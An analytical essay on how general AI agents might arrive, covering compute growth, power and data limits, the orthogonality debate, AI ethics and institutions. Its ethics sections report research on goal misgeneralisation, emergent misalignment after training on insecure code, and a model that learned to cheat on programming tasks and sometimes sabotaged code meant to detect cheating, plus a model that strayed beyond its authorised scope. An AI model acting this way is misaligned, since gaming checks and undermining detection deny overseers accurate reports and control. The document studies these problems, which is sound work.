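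These rates allow a comparison between Grok 4 and Cotra's anchors, which assume 2020 algorithms. At 3 times a year, five years of algorithmic progress multiplies Grok 4's compute by 243, to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above Cotra's lifetime median and about 1/80 of her short-horizon median. At 6 times a year, the result is 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a third of the short-horizon median.

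Grok 4 has not had an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, even after Cotra's adjustment. She gave that anchor a weight of only 5%, so this evidence hardly affects her overall forecast. The short-horizon anchor will be a better test, and models could reach it soon.

### How long would a factor of 10,000 take?

Suppose a general agent needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest models. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time in years is:

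$$t = \frac{\ln 10{,}000}{\ln g}$$

If physical compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic progress contributes another factor of 3, g is 15 and the wait is about 3.4 years. Without any algorithmic progress, the wait is 5.7 years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years for a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute 5×, algorithms 6× | 30× | 2.7 |
| Physical compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 3.4 |
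| Cautious total from Genewein and colleagues | 10× | 4.0 |
| Physical compute 5×, algorithms unchanged | 5× | 5.7 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms 3× | 4.5× | 6.1 |
| Growth that Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6× | 7.2 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms 1.3× | 1.95× | 13.8 |

The wait depends more on how fast computing power grows, which is uncertain, than on how much the agent needs. With growth of 15 times a year, needing a million times as much compute instead of 10,000 times would raise the wait from 3.4 years to 5.1. Halting the growth in spending would by itself add nearly three years.

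The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related objection, that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. If growth never stops, any requirement will eventually be met. If training compute grew 15-fold each year, Grok 4's successors would meet even the evolution anchor in about ten years. But the largest training run would then need roughly ten times the world's present electricity supply, even if chips became 1.5 times as energy-efficient every year.

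### Power, chips, data and money

The limits are easier to see for a single training run. Over 3.4 years of 15-fold annual growth, algorithms contribute a factor of about 42 and physical compute a factor of about 240. The table compares a run the size of Grok 4's with one 240 times as large. It assumes both runs last 100 days, the first uses chips like Nvidia's H100 and 15 trillion tokens of text, and later chips do four times as much for the same money and power.

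| Resource | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 145,000 | 9 million |
| Power | 200 megawatts | 12 gigawatts |
| Cost | $500 million | $30 billion |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens | 230 trillion tokens |

These calculations are rough, and a longer run would need fewer chips and less power at any one time. Twelve gigawatts, the output of about twelve large nuclear reactors, is hard to deliver to one site. A company could spread a run over several sites, but the chips would then have to exchange results over long distances. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. They expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips.

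Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between chips and memory can take longer than calculating. Adding chips then helps less and less unless memory and connections improve too.

The text requirement assumes that developers increase weights and data in proportion, so data grows with the square root of compute. Estimates of all usable public text centre on about 300 trillion tokens, so one training run would use most of it. Developers can generate data with models and simulations instead. Training repeatedly on a model's unfiltered output can make later models worse, but this is less of a problem when a program can check the output, as with code or mathematics. Data therefore looks like a tighter limit for work that is hard to check.

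Spending may be able to keep growing for longer. Cotra assumed that no project would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, ten times the cost in the table. Once spending reached that limit, it could grow only as fast as the economy, and effective compute would grow at roughly the 4.5 times a year shown earlier. Investors would probably want to see large profits long before then.

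### Running agents takes compute too

Training a network takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, while running it takes about 2. Running a model has therefore used as much computation as training it did after the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. Meta's Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after processing 45 trillion.

By the same figures, running an agent appears to take far less computation than a brain does. At four tokens a second, about human reading speed, Llama 3 70B uses roughly 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, more than a thousand times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. It also has about 4,000 times fewer weights than Cotra expected a transformative model to have. Either general agents will have to be much larger, or her anchors overestimate the size they need. The second possibility looks more plausible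 than it did in 2020, because small models have turned out to be far more capable than expected for their size.

The chips for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run could in principle run about 8 million copies of Llama 3 70B, each producing 50 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips that generate text are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Even so, a company that can afford to train a general agent could probably run a great many copies of it as soon as training ended.

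The cost of a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a given workload drops at least fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They report that prices have fallen even faster, 5- to 13-fold a year depending on the study. But the most capable agents may keep getting larger and thinking for longer, so the best agent could stay expensive even as older ones become cheap.

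Companies also need compute for experiments. Researchers test their ideas on smaller models before an expensive training run, and most of these ideas fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, only about $2 billion of it to serve users. Most of the rest went to research and experiments rather than the final training of released models. Forecasts based on the largest training run therefore leave out much of the compute used to improve the next one.

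### Can compute replace ideas?

So far, "algorithms 3×" has represented a steady supply of new ideas that doesn't depend on compute. Genewein and colleagues support this view, writing that the gains come largely from many small changes that add up. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reached a different conclusion in 2025. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by training small models with and without particular improvements.

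The improvements they tested made less than a tenfold difference, and they estimated that others would add less than another tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older network design, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute. If an idea doubled efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that gain doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, it would multiply efficiency by 256 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

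If this is right, multiplying 5 by 3 is misleading. Part of the 3 exists only because compute was growing, so algorithmic progress would also slow if spending stopped growing, and the row in the earlier table that combines flat spending with algorithms at 3× would be too optimistic. It would also mean that researchers with small budgets can overlook an important idea because it barely helps at their scale.

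History gives some support to this. Epoch AI notes that many methods that succeeded in the past decade were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning likewise worked only once large pretrained models were available. In these cases researchers still needed the idea, but more compute let them find out which of many old ideas worked.

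### Experiments or researchers?

AI agents could speed up the search for missing ideas if a shortage of researchers is holding it back. Genewein and colleagues note that keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company using AI researchers could increase their number 18-fold by running more copies, perhaps within hours. But those copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and experiments tend to get larger as the models do.

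Economists describe this trade-off with a formula in which K is the compute for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and both start at 1:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Y is the rate of research progress, and ρ (rho) sets how well researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Suppose a company uses AI to multiply its researchers by 1,000 but gets no more compute.

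| How well researchers replace compute | ρ | Research speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.5 | 266 times |
| Moderately | close to 0 | 32 times |
| Badly | −1 | 2 times |

In the last case, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the rate of progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted a formula like this to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers seemed to replace compute easily when Whitfill and Wu measured it as a simple total, but researchers hardly replaced it at all when they counted how many experiments each company could run at the scale of the best models. The data don't show which measure is right.

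Gundlach's results favour the measure based on large experiments, because small experiments would have underestimated the most valuable improvements. METR's finding that AI use explained most of Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 is evidence against that measure, though economists have disputed the finding. Better researchers might also need fewer experiments if they can tell in advance which ones will fail.

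The computing power needed may differ from one missing ability to another. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation cheaply on small networks, but couldn't afford to study it systematically on large language models. More researchers could produce more ideas of this kind, but somebody would still have to pay for the computing power to test them in the networks that agents use.

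## Does a general agent require advances in ethics?

More computing power and better algorithms make an agent better at reaching its goals, whatever they are. People who say that a general agent also requires progress in ethics usually mean one of three claims, each of which can be held without the other two. Some hold that ethical competence is part of general intelligence, so an agent without it wouldn't be general. Others think that an agent could be general without ethical competence, but that nobody could rely on such an agent or responsibly release it. A few think that building a general agent would be wrong until people have settled certain ethical questions.

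### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard case against treating ethics as part of intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

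Bostrom's argument depends largely on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, he argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a powerful agent might lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

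In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent from Hutter's theory. Changing AIXI's reward changes what it does but not how well it plans.

The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move too easily from this bare possibility to the conclusion that AI is likely to be hostile. That is a fair criticism of some arguments about risk. But the bare possibility is enough to answer whether general intelligence includes ethical conduct, because a single possible general agent without it would show that it doesn't.

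### The objection from reflection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reply that the orthogonality thesis is true only of a limited kind of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence finds the means to a given goal. General intelligence, the kind people have, also includes asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide it's better to lose.

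Müller and Cannon argue that a dangerous AI would also need the ability to reflect on its goals. A chess program that considers only the board is not a threat. In the usual scenarios, it becomes dangerous when it works out that it could win by taking over the electricity supply or killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think that far beyond the board would not also consider whether winning matters.

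Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++, and a list of thoughts it supposedly could or couldn't have. The table sorts five of these thoughts by what the program would need to reach them. As Müller and Cannon describe the usual argument, the program could reach only the first.

| Thought | What it requires |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | A prediction |
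| Dominating the world may cause suffering | A prediction |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Any goal that inconsistency would obstruct |
| Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal | A standard other than winning |
| Some things matter more than winning at Go | A standard other than winning |

Sorting the thoughts this way puts the line in a different place, but the line isn't arbitrary. A program whose only goal is winning can reach the first three thoughts, because they help it win or are true. It can understand the last two, but it has no reason to accept them unless it already values something besides winning.

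*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains why reflection might leave an AI's goal unchanged. Suppose an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It would switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ if it did, but only because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

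Häggström admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. The assumption would fail if three disputed philosophical views were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Someone who gave each view an even chance, independently of the others, would give a one in eight chance that all three are true.

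Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that an agent might see what is right without being motivated to do it. They answer that this claim needs its own argument. There is at least some evidence for the claim in ordinary life, since many people think they ought to give more to charity and don't.

Even an agent that followed the moral facts might not be good for people. Häggström cites an example from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. If morality turned out to require maximizing pleasure, an ethical superintelligence would have reason to replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

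Müller and Cannon's picture may still fit today's agents better than it fits AlphaGo+++. A language model has no single final goal that a programmer wrote down. Training leaves it with many dispositions, some absorbed from human writing, and it could criticise one in light of the others, as people do. The result would depend on the dispositions it starts with.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Häggström grants that a superintelligence could think any thought a person can, including every moral one. Ethical understanding is part of general ability, because an agent competent at most kinds of cognitive work will have to predict which remark would humiliate a colleague and explain why breaking a promise is wrong. The two sides disagree about whether this understanding leads to good conduct, and neither has shown that it must or that it can't.

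### Could an agent learn ethics the way a child does?

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton gives the best argument that understanding and conduct are hard to separate. Infants learn about people much as they learn about objects, by forming expectations and noticing when those expectations fail. To predict other people, a child has to represent goals and beliefs that differ from her own, and she uses the same ability to recognise that someone has been harmed. By three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule if they find it harmful or unfair. Railton concludes that ethical sensitivity grows out of general learning, so removing it might damage an agent's other abilities.

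Railton cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to be bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves. This is weak evidence about machines, because in people a single underlying condition could cause both these problems and the lack of moral concern. He also mentions intelligent, manipulative people who do well by exploiting others. He answers that they can exploit a community's shared knowledge but couldn't build and sustain such a community. That's plausible, but an AI agent doesn't have to build one, because language models learned from text that people in such communities had already written.

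Railton's classroom polls suggest what ethical learning might consist of. He asked students at the University of Michigan about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone acts in a way that kills one other person.

| How the one person dies | Students who said one should do it |
|---|---|
| You pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards him | About 80% |
| You push him off a footbridge into its path | About 25% |
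| You beckon to him so that he steps in front of it | 30–40% |
| You wave the five off the track, and he misreads the wave and steps onto it | 70–90% |

Trust explains the pattern better than physical force does, since beckoning involves no force. Most students said they would trust a roommate less after learning that he had pushed the man or beckoned to him, but not after learning that he had pulled the lever or waved. Railton thinks they were partly judging what kind of person would do such a thing. He calls the polls only suggestive, since they had no experimental controls.

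He also suggested that machines might pick up the ethically relevant features of situations through general learning, as they were then picking up grammar. This has held up well, since language models now discuss moral problems fluently though no one programmed a moral theory into them. The abstract of his lecture in the University of Oxford's *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics (Lecture 3)* (2022) still leaves open how far such learning could go.

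### Why rules stop working

Even if a general agent could exist without behaving well, people might be unable to use it safely. Narrow agents seldom pose this problem. The designers of a chess program can restrict it to legal moves, but a general agent encounters situations that its designers never considered.

Suppose that whether an action is acceptable depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the client has consented or a child is involved. There are 1,024 combinations, and a person could just about review them all. With thirty facts there are over a billion, which is too many for a person to review.

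Developers can write broader rules, but these need interpretation. As Railton points out, people disagree about the basic principles of ethics, and even the principles they agree on don't specify what counts as harm in a particular case or when changed circumstances release someone from a promise. Rules also conflict. An agent told to protect confidential information and to prevent serious injury has to choose between the two instructions when a patient's private message mentions a plan to hurt someone.

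A general agent also works for several people at once. A sales manager may tell it to promise delivery by Friday after the warehouse has told it Friday is impossible. Instructions are often vague, too. "Get the number of complaints down" could mean fixing the product or hiding the complaints form. A new employee knows without asking which one the boss means.

Railton therefore wants agents that are uncertain about the goals they receive and can refuse some commands. He accepts that an agent with this much independence is dangerous, but thinks a highly capable agent without it would be more dangerous.

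### When the skill carries over and the goal doesn't

Training on examples of good behaviour might replace rules, but an agent can learn the wrong lesson from them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one video game, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

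Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in an unfamiliar setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. In one example, the agent was correctly rewarded for getting a coin, but going right earned just as much during training, so nothing in the reward favoured the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses a broader definition that covers systems trained by any method, but requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

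Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having, and the agent learned to treat collecting them as a goal in itself. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

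*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased estimate of what is rewarding, improving its predictions can make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing the training situations automatically also helps. The method selects situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and in these the intended goal and the substitute tend to call for different actions. But developers can only separate two goals in training if the situations they use distinguish them, which is much harder to arrange for "serve the customer's interests" than for a coin.

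### Goals left over from earlier training

Language models go through several stages of training, so it matters whether the last stage replaces the goals learned earlier. Brown and Young studied this with 108 small agents in mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most then had a second stage of training with a target also defined by colour and shape. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

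They checked whether each agent's choices fitted a simple formula:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here, s is a score for how much the agent values an object. If a red cross scores 2 and a blue ring scores 1, the agent should pick the cross 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even for objects that nobody had trained them to choose between.

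After the second stage, the agent still valued features of the first target, even when the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new target's other feature much less. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

Brown and Young could predict many of these results from an agent's training history, but predicting them without that history looks difficult. In their mazes, shape usually influenced later choices more than colour. But colour had more influence in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

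All of these agents were tiny compared with a language model, and none could read an instruction. A user can tell a modern agent to get the coin. That removes the easiest cases of goal misgeneralisation but leaves open the harder question of what a model has learned about when to follow instructions.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Emergent misalignment is evidence that a language model's conduct can also change in unexpected ways. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

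Training on the same insecure code didn't cause this change when users said they wanted the code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code. This resembles Railton's explanation of the trolley polls, that people judge an act by what it suggests about a person's character.

Other teams have reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) caused it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters controlled much of the misaligned behaviour. Training on a few hundred good examples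 largely reversed the misalignment.

Researchers in those experiments chose bad data on purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to ordinary development. They had a model read about ways to cheat, then let it learn to cheat on real programming exercises from the company's own training. The model went on to misbehave in other ways, and in 12% of attempts at one task it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't go on to worse misbehavior.

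These results make it harder to treat ethics as a separate component that developers can add at the end. They also offer some hope, because if bad conduct spreads from narrow examples, good conduct may spread too. The small number of examples needed for repair is also encouraging, though researchers can only repair faults they have noticed.

### A release that waited

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the model's conduct rather than a lack of ability. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

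This supports the claim that companies can't responsibly release a capable agent without some assurance about how it will behave, but it gives much less support to the claim that they need an advance in ethics. Nobody disputes that an agent should stay within its authorised scope, just as nobody in the coin experiment doubted that the agent should get the coin. The difficulty was getting the system to do what its developers had already chosen. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and if that model behaves better, engineering is a more likely explanation than progress in moral philosophy over two months.

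The decision also came from a company testing its own model against its own standard. An agent could pass such a test by staying within an authorised scope that is itself harmful, such as monitoring workers' private messages for an employer. Deciding what people may authorise is an ethical question that better engineering won't settle.

### Choosing values when people disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers don't need to find the true moral theory. People with different moral beliefs have to live with the same systems, so he looks for principles they could all regard as fair. He considers three ways to find them. Developers could start from values that many traditions share, such as human rights. They could ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Or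 they could combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

Each runs into difficulty with a real decision. Suppose an office agent discovers that an employee has stolen from the firm. It could call the police, tell the manager or say nothing. Human rights don't settle the matter, and people who imagine not knowing whether they are the thief or the owner may still disagree. Voting can fail as well:

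| Group (equal in size) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Police | Manager | Nothing |
| B | Manager | Nothing | Police |
| C | Nothing | Police | Manager |

Two-thirds prefer the police to the manager, two-thirds prefer the manager to doing nothing, and two-thirds prefer doing nothing to the police, so every option loses to another. A voting rule can still pick a winner, but the result depends on which rule the developers chose.

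Opinions also change. Railton asked successive classes whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, killing its passenger, to save five pedestrians. Over several years, support for swerving rose from 35% to 65%. If a company had built the majority view into its cars at the start, those cars would later have been following a minority view. An agent therefore needs values that can be revised, and somebody has to decide who may revise them.

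Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that people will ever agree on one set of values. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they argue that people mostly get along by learning what is appropriate in each setting. For example, a joke that suits a comedy club may be cruel at a funeral. They also argue that communities maintain these norms by approving and disapproving of behaviour. On this view, a general agent needs to learn many local norms and recognise which apply.

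This describes everyday conduct well, and it suits language models, which are good at picking up context. But an agent that only learned local norms would also learn bad ones. In an office where everyone hides safety problems from inspectors, hiding them counts as appropriate. Railton's three-year-olds object to unfair rules, which this agent couldn't do. To object, an agent would need a standard from outside the office, and that brings back the disagreement Gabriel was trying to manage.

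An agent can be useful before these ethical questions are completely solved. Institutions already employ people who disagree about ethics, and they manage with job descriptions, complaints procedures and the right to refuse. But copies of a model tend to share their mistakes, so a model's poor judgement can do more damage than one employee's.

### Good answers and moral competence

Developers also need to know whether an agent's ethical judgement is good, and the agent's own words are weak evidence of that. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

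Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) got a less favorable result when they changed the wording of dilemmas. Most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" regardless of the phrasing. Such a model might say "no" both to "Should I report my friend?" and to "Should I keep quiet?", which is contradictory advice. People in the study didn't show this bias. The models also favored inaction over action more strongly than people did.

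The two studies are compatible because an answer can be thoughtful and well argued even if wording the question differently would have produced an equally thoughtful argument for the opposite conclusion. Readers who see only one answer can't detect this inconsistency. The tested models are older than the agents of late 2026, which may be more consistent.

In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model may do well on a familiar dilemma because its training text contained hundreds of discussions of it. A better test would use unfamiliar cases and change one detail at a time. For example, the answer should change if a patient withdraws consent, but not if the options are reordered.

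Even a model that passed a written ethics test might behave differently at work. A written dilemma lists the relevant facts and makes clear that there is a moral choice to make, but an agent halfway through a ten-hour programming job has to notice for itself that the quickest solution would expose customers' data. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, after standard safety training, their model behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Developers would therefore learn more from testing conduct during long jobs than from better questionnaires.

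Progress on such tests would be an advance in ethics in a fairly modest sense. Philosophers would need to say which details should matter and engineers would need to build the situations, but they wouldn't need to agree on a theory.

### Would building one be wrong?

The remaining arguments are about whether anyone is entitled to build a general agent, not about what such an agent would lack, so a company could ignore them and still build one.

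The argument from consent is that a general agent could change almost everyone's work and might put everyone in danger, yet a few companies are deciding for everybody. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The usual reply is that nobody asked the public to approve electricity or the internet. This is a good answer to a demand for everyone's agreement, which would have blocked nearly every important invention, but a weaker one to a demand for some form of democratic approval, which many countries already require for nuclear power stations. The consent argument is also stronger for systems that could cause irreversible harm, because people can't withdraw their consent afterwards.

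A related argument is that if general agents do most paid work, the income may go mainly to their owners. Governments could tax it, and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Workers' bargaining power comes partly from employers' need for their labour, so it might be harder to win a fair share once agents do most of the work. Someone could still object that distribution can wait until there is something to distribute, and that delay harms people whom better medicine would have saved. The loss of bargaining power is a good reason to agree on the terms early, but a weaker reason not to build the agent at all.

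The agents themselves might also have interests that matter. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise morally significant in the near future. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering. Scale is part of the concern. If there is a 1% chance that a model can suffer and a company runs 8 million copies, the expected number of suffering beings is 80,000. That average is slightly misleading because the copies are alike, so either all can suffer or none can.

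Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, describes the resulting dilemma. People may sacrifice human interests if they give full rights to systems that feel nothing, but they may commit a very large wrong if they deny rights to systems that have moral status. He recommends not creating systems whose moral status is seriously in doubt. Asking the systems won't settle the doubt, because a developer can train a model to claim feelings or to deny them.

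Critics reply that if multiplying a small probability by a large number could justify a ban, it would also justify banning many things people do without hesitation, such as driving through swarms of insects. A ban also has drawbacks, and nobody knows whether a conscious agent's life would be bad rather than good. The argument also depends on whether an agent can suffer, which is a separate question from whether it is general. Mistreating a narrow system that could suffer would still be wrong, and a general agent might feel nothing. Railton adds that agents without feelings could still make and keep agreements with people, so people may owe them honest dealing.

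## How do institutions affect the path from narrow to general agents?

AI companies mostly build what they can test and sell. Firms, courts, regulators and professions influence both, so they affect which abilities agents acquire as well as how fast agents spread. For example, if hospitals buy only tools that a doctor can check, developers have little reason to build a medical agent that works alone.

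Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known account of how institutions slow technology down. They argued in a 2025 essay that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to make full use of them. The early steps depend on lessons from the later ones.

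### What agents learn from being used

AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within hours, because it could play against itself. Waymo's cars have needed many years of road trials, since some problems appear only on real streets. Second Thoughts mentions a parking lot where idle Waymo cars kept honking at each other in the middle of the night.

The software company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which Second Thoughts quotes, reports that the program seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

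AI companies learn things from deployment that they can't learn in a laboratory, but their customers control access to much of this knowledge. Programmers publish huge amounts of code and let coding agents work alongside them, but hospitals have to keep patients' records private, and many firms treat their methods as trade secrets. Some knowledge is never written down, such as which official to phone when a shipment gets stuck. Agents will probably stay weaker in these fields until customers give them access, and a general agent has to be competent in most of them.

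Researchers who expect fast timelines might answer that a superhuman coding agent would develop general skills, such as planning, and could then learn other work with little feedback. That depends on how well skills learned on checkable work transfer to other work, and the evidence on this is still mixed.

### Who pays for a mistake?

Suppose a firm pays $5,000 a month to process 1,000 invoices by hand. A narrow invoice agent would cost $1 per invoice and get 5 of the 1,000 wrong, while a general agent would cost 20 cents per invoice and get 30 wrong. Which agent costs the firm less depends on how much a mistake costs and who pays for it.

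| Cost of each mistake | Narrow agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| $20, paid by the firm | $1,100 | $800 |
| $200, paid by the firm | $2,000 | $6,200 |
| $200, paid by the firm's customers | $1,000 | $200 |

The firm buys the general agent when mistakes are cheap, and that agent can probably do other office work too. If mistakes are expensive, the firm buys the narrow agent, because errors would make the general one cost more than the clerks. But if customers have to bear the loss, the firm chooses the general agent even then, and the customers lose $6,000 a month. Liability law therefore helps determine whether firms buy more reliable agents or more general ones.

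Courts and tribunals have begun to decide who pays for an AI system's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Making firms pay for harm their agents cause doesn't always make the agents safer. A firm may have an employee approve everything the agent does, which gives the firm someone to blame. But a person who clicks "approve" 500 times a day may not catch many mistakes.

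### Identity, payment and records

An agent that can plan a conference may still be unable to book the hall, because the venue can't tell whom the agent works for or whether it is allowed to spend the money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say governance has to address authentication, identification and infrastructure for dealings between agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) adds payment, since an agent doing research for one organisation would need a way to compensate other agents for the resources it uses.

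For a hotel booking, a shared system might work like this:

1. The customer signs a digital statement that the agent may spend up to $300 on one room.
2. The hotel's computer checks the signature and the agent's identity.
3. The agent pays, and both sides keep a record.
4. If the agent has booked the wrong city, the record helps to establish whose mistake it was.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements of this kind. Such systems let an agent do more without making it more intelligent. They would also help specialised agents hire one another, as they would need to in a general system made of specialists.

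Companies can also keep rivals' agents off their platforms. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the start-up's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. If large platforms can refuse outside agents, their own agents will get most of the practice and the data.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider what would happen if agents that do long jobs with little supervision spread across the economy. One difficulty they raise is that machine learning leaves an agent's goals opaque, so nobody can be sure what it is optimising. Employment contracts work partly because most people want pay and a good reputation, which may not motivate an agent.

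Employers use audits, insurance and spending limits to manage staff whose minds they can't read. These should work for agents too, as long as someone with money is liable, because an agent with no assets has nothing to lose in court. Insurance is harder to arrange when a thousand firms use copies of one model, because a hidden fault could affect all of them in the same week and the insurer couldn't count on most customers having no claim.

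### From a hospital alarm to a general medical agent

In medicine, an agent might gain authority in roughly these steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alarm | Flags patients who may have sepsis | A doctor |
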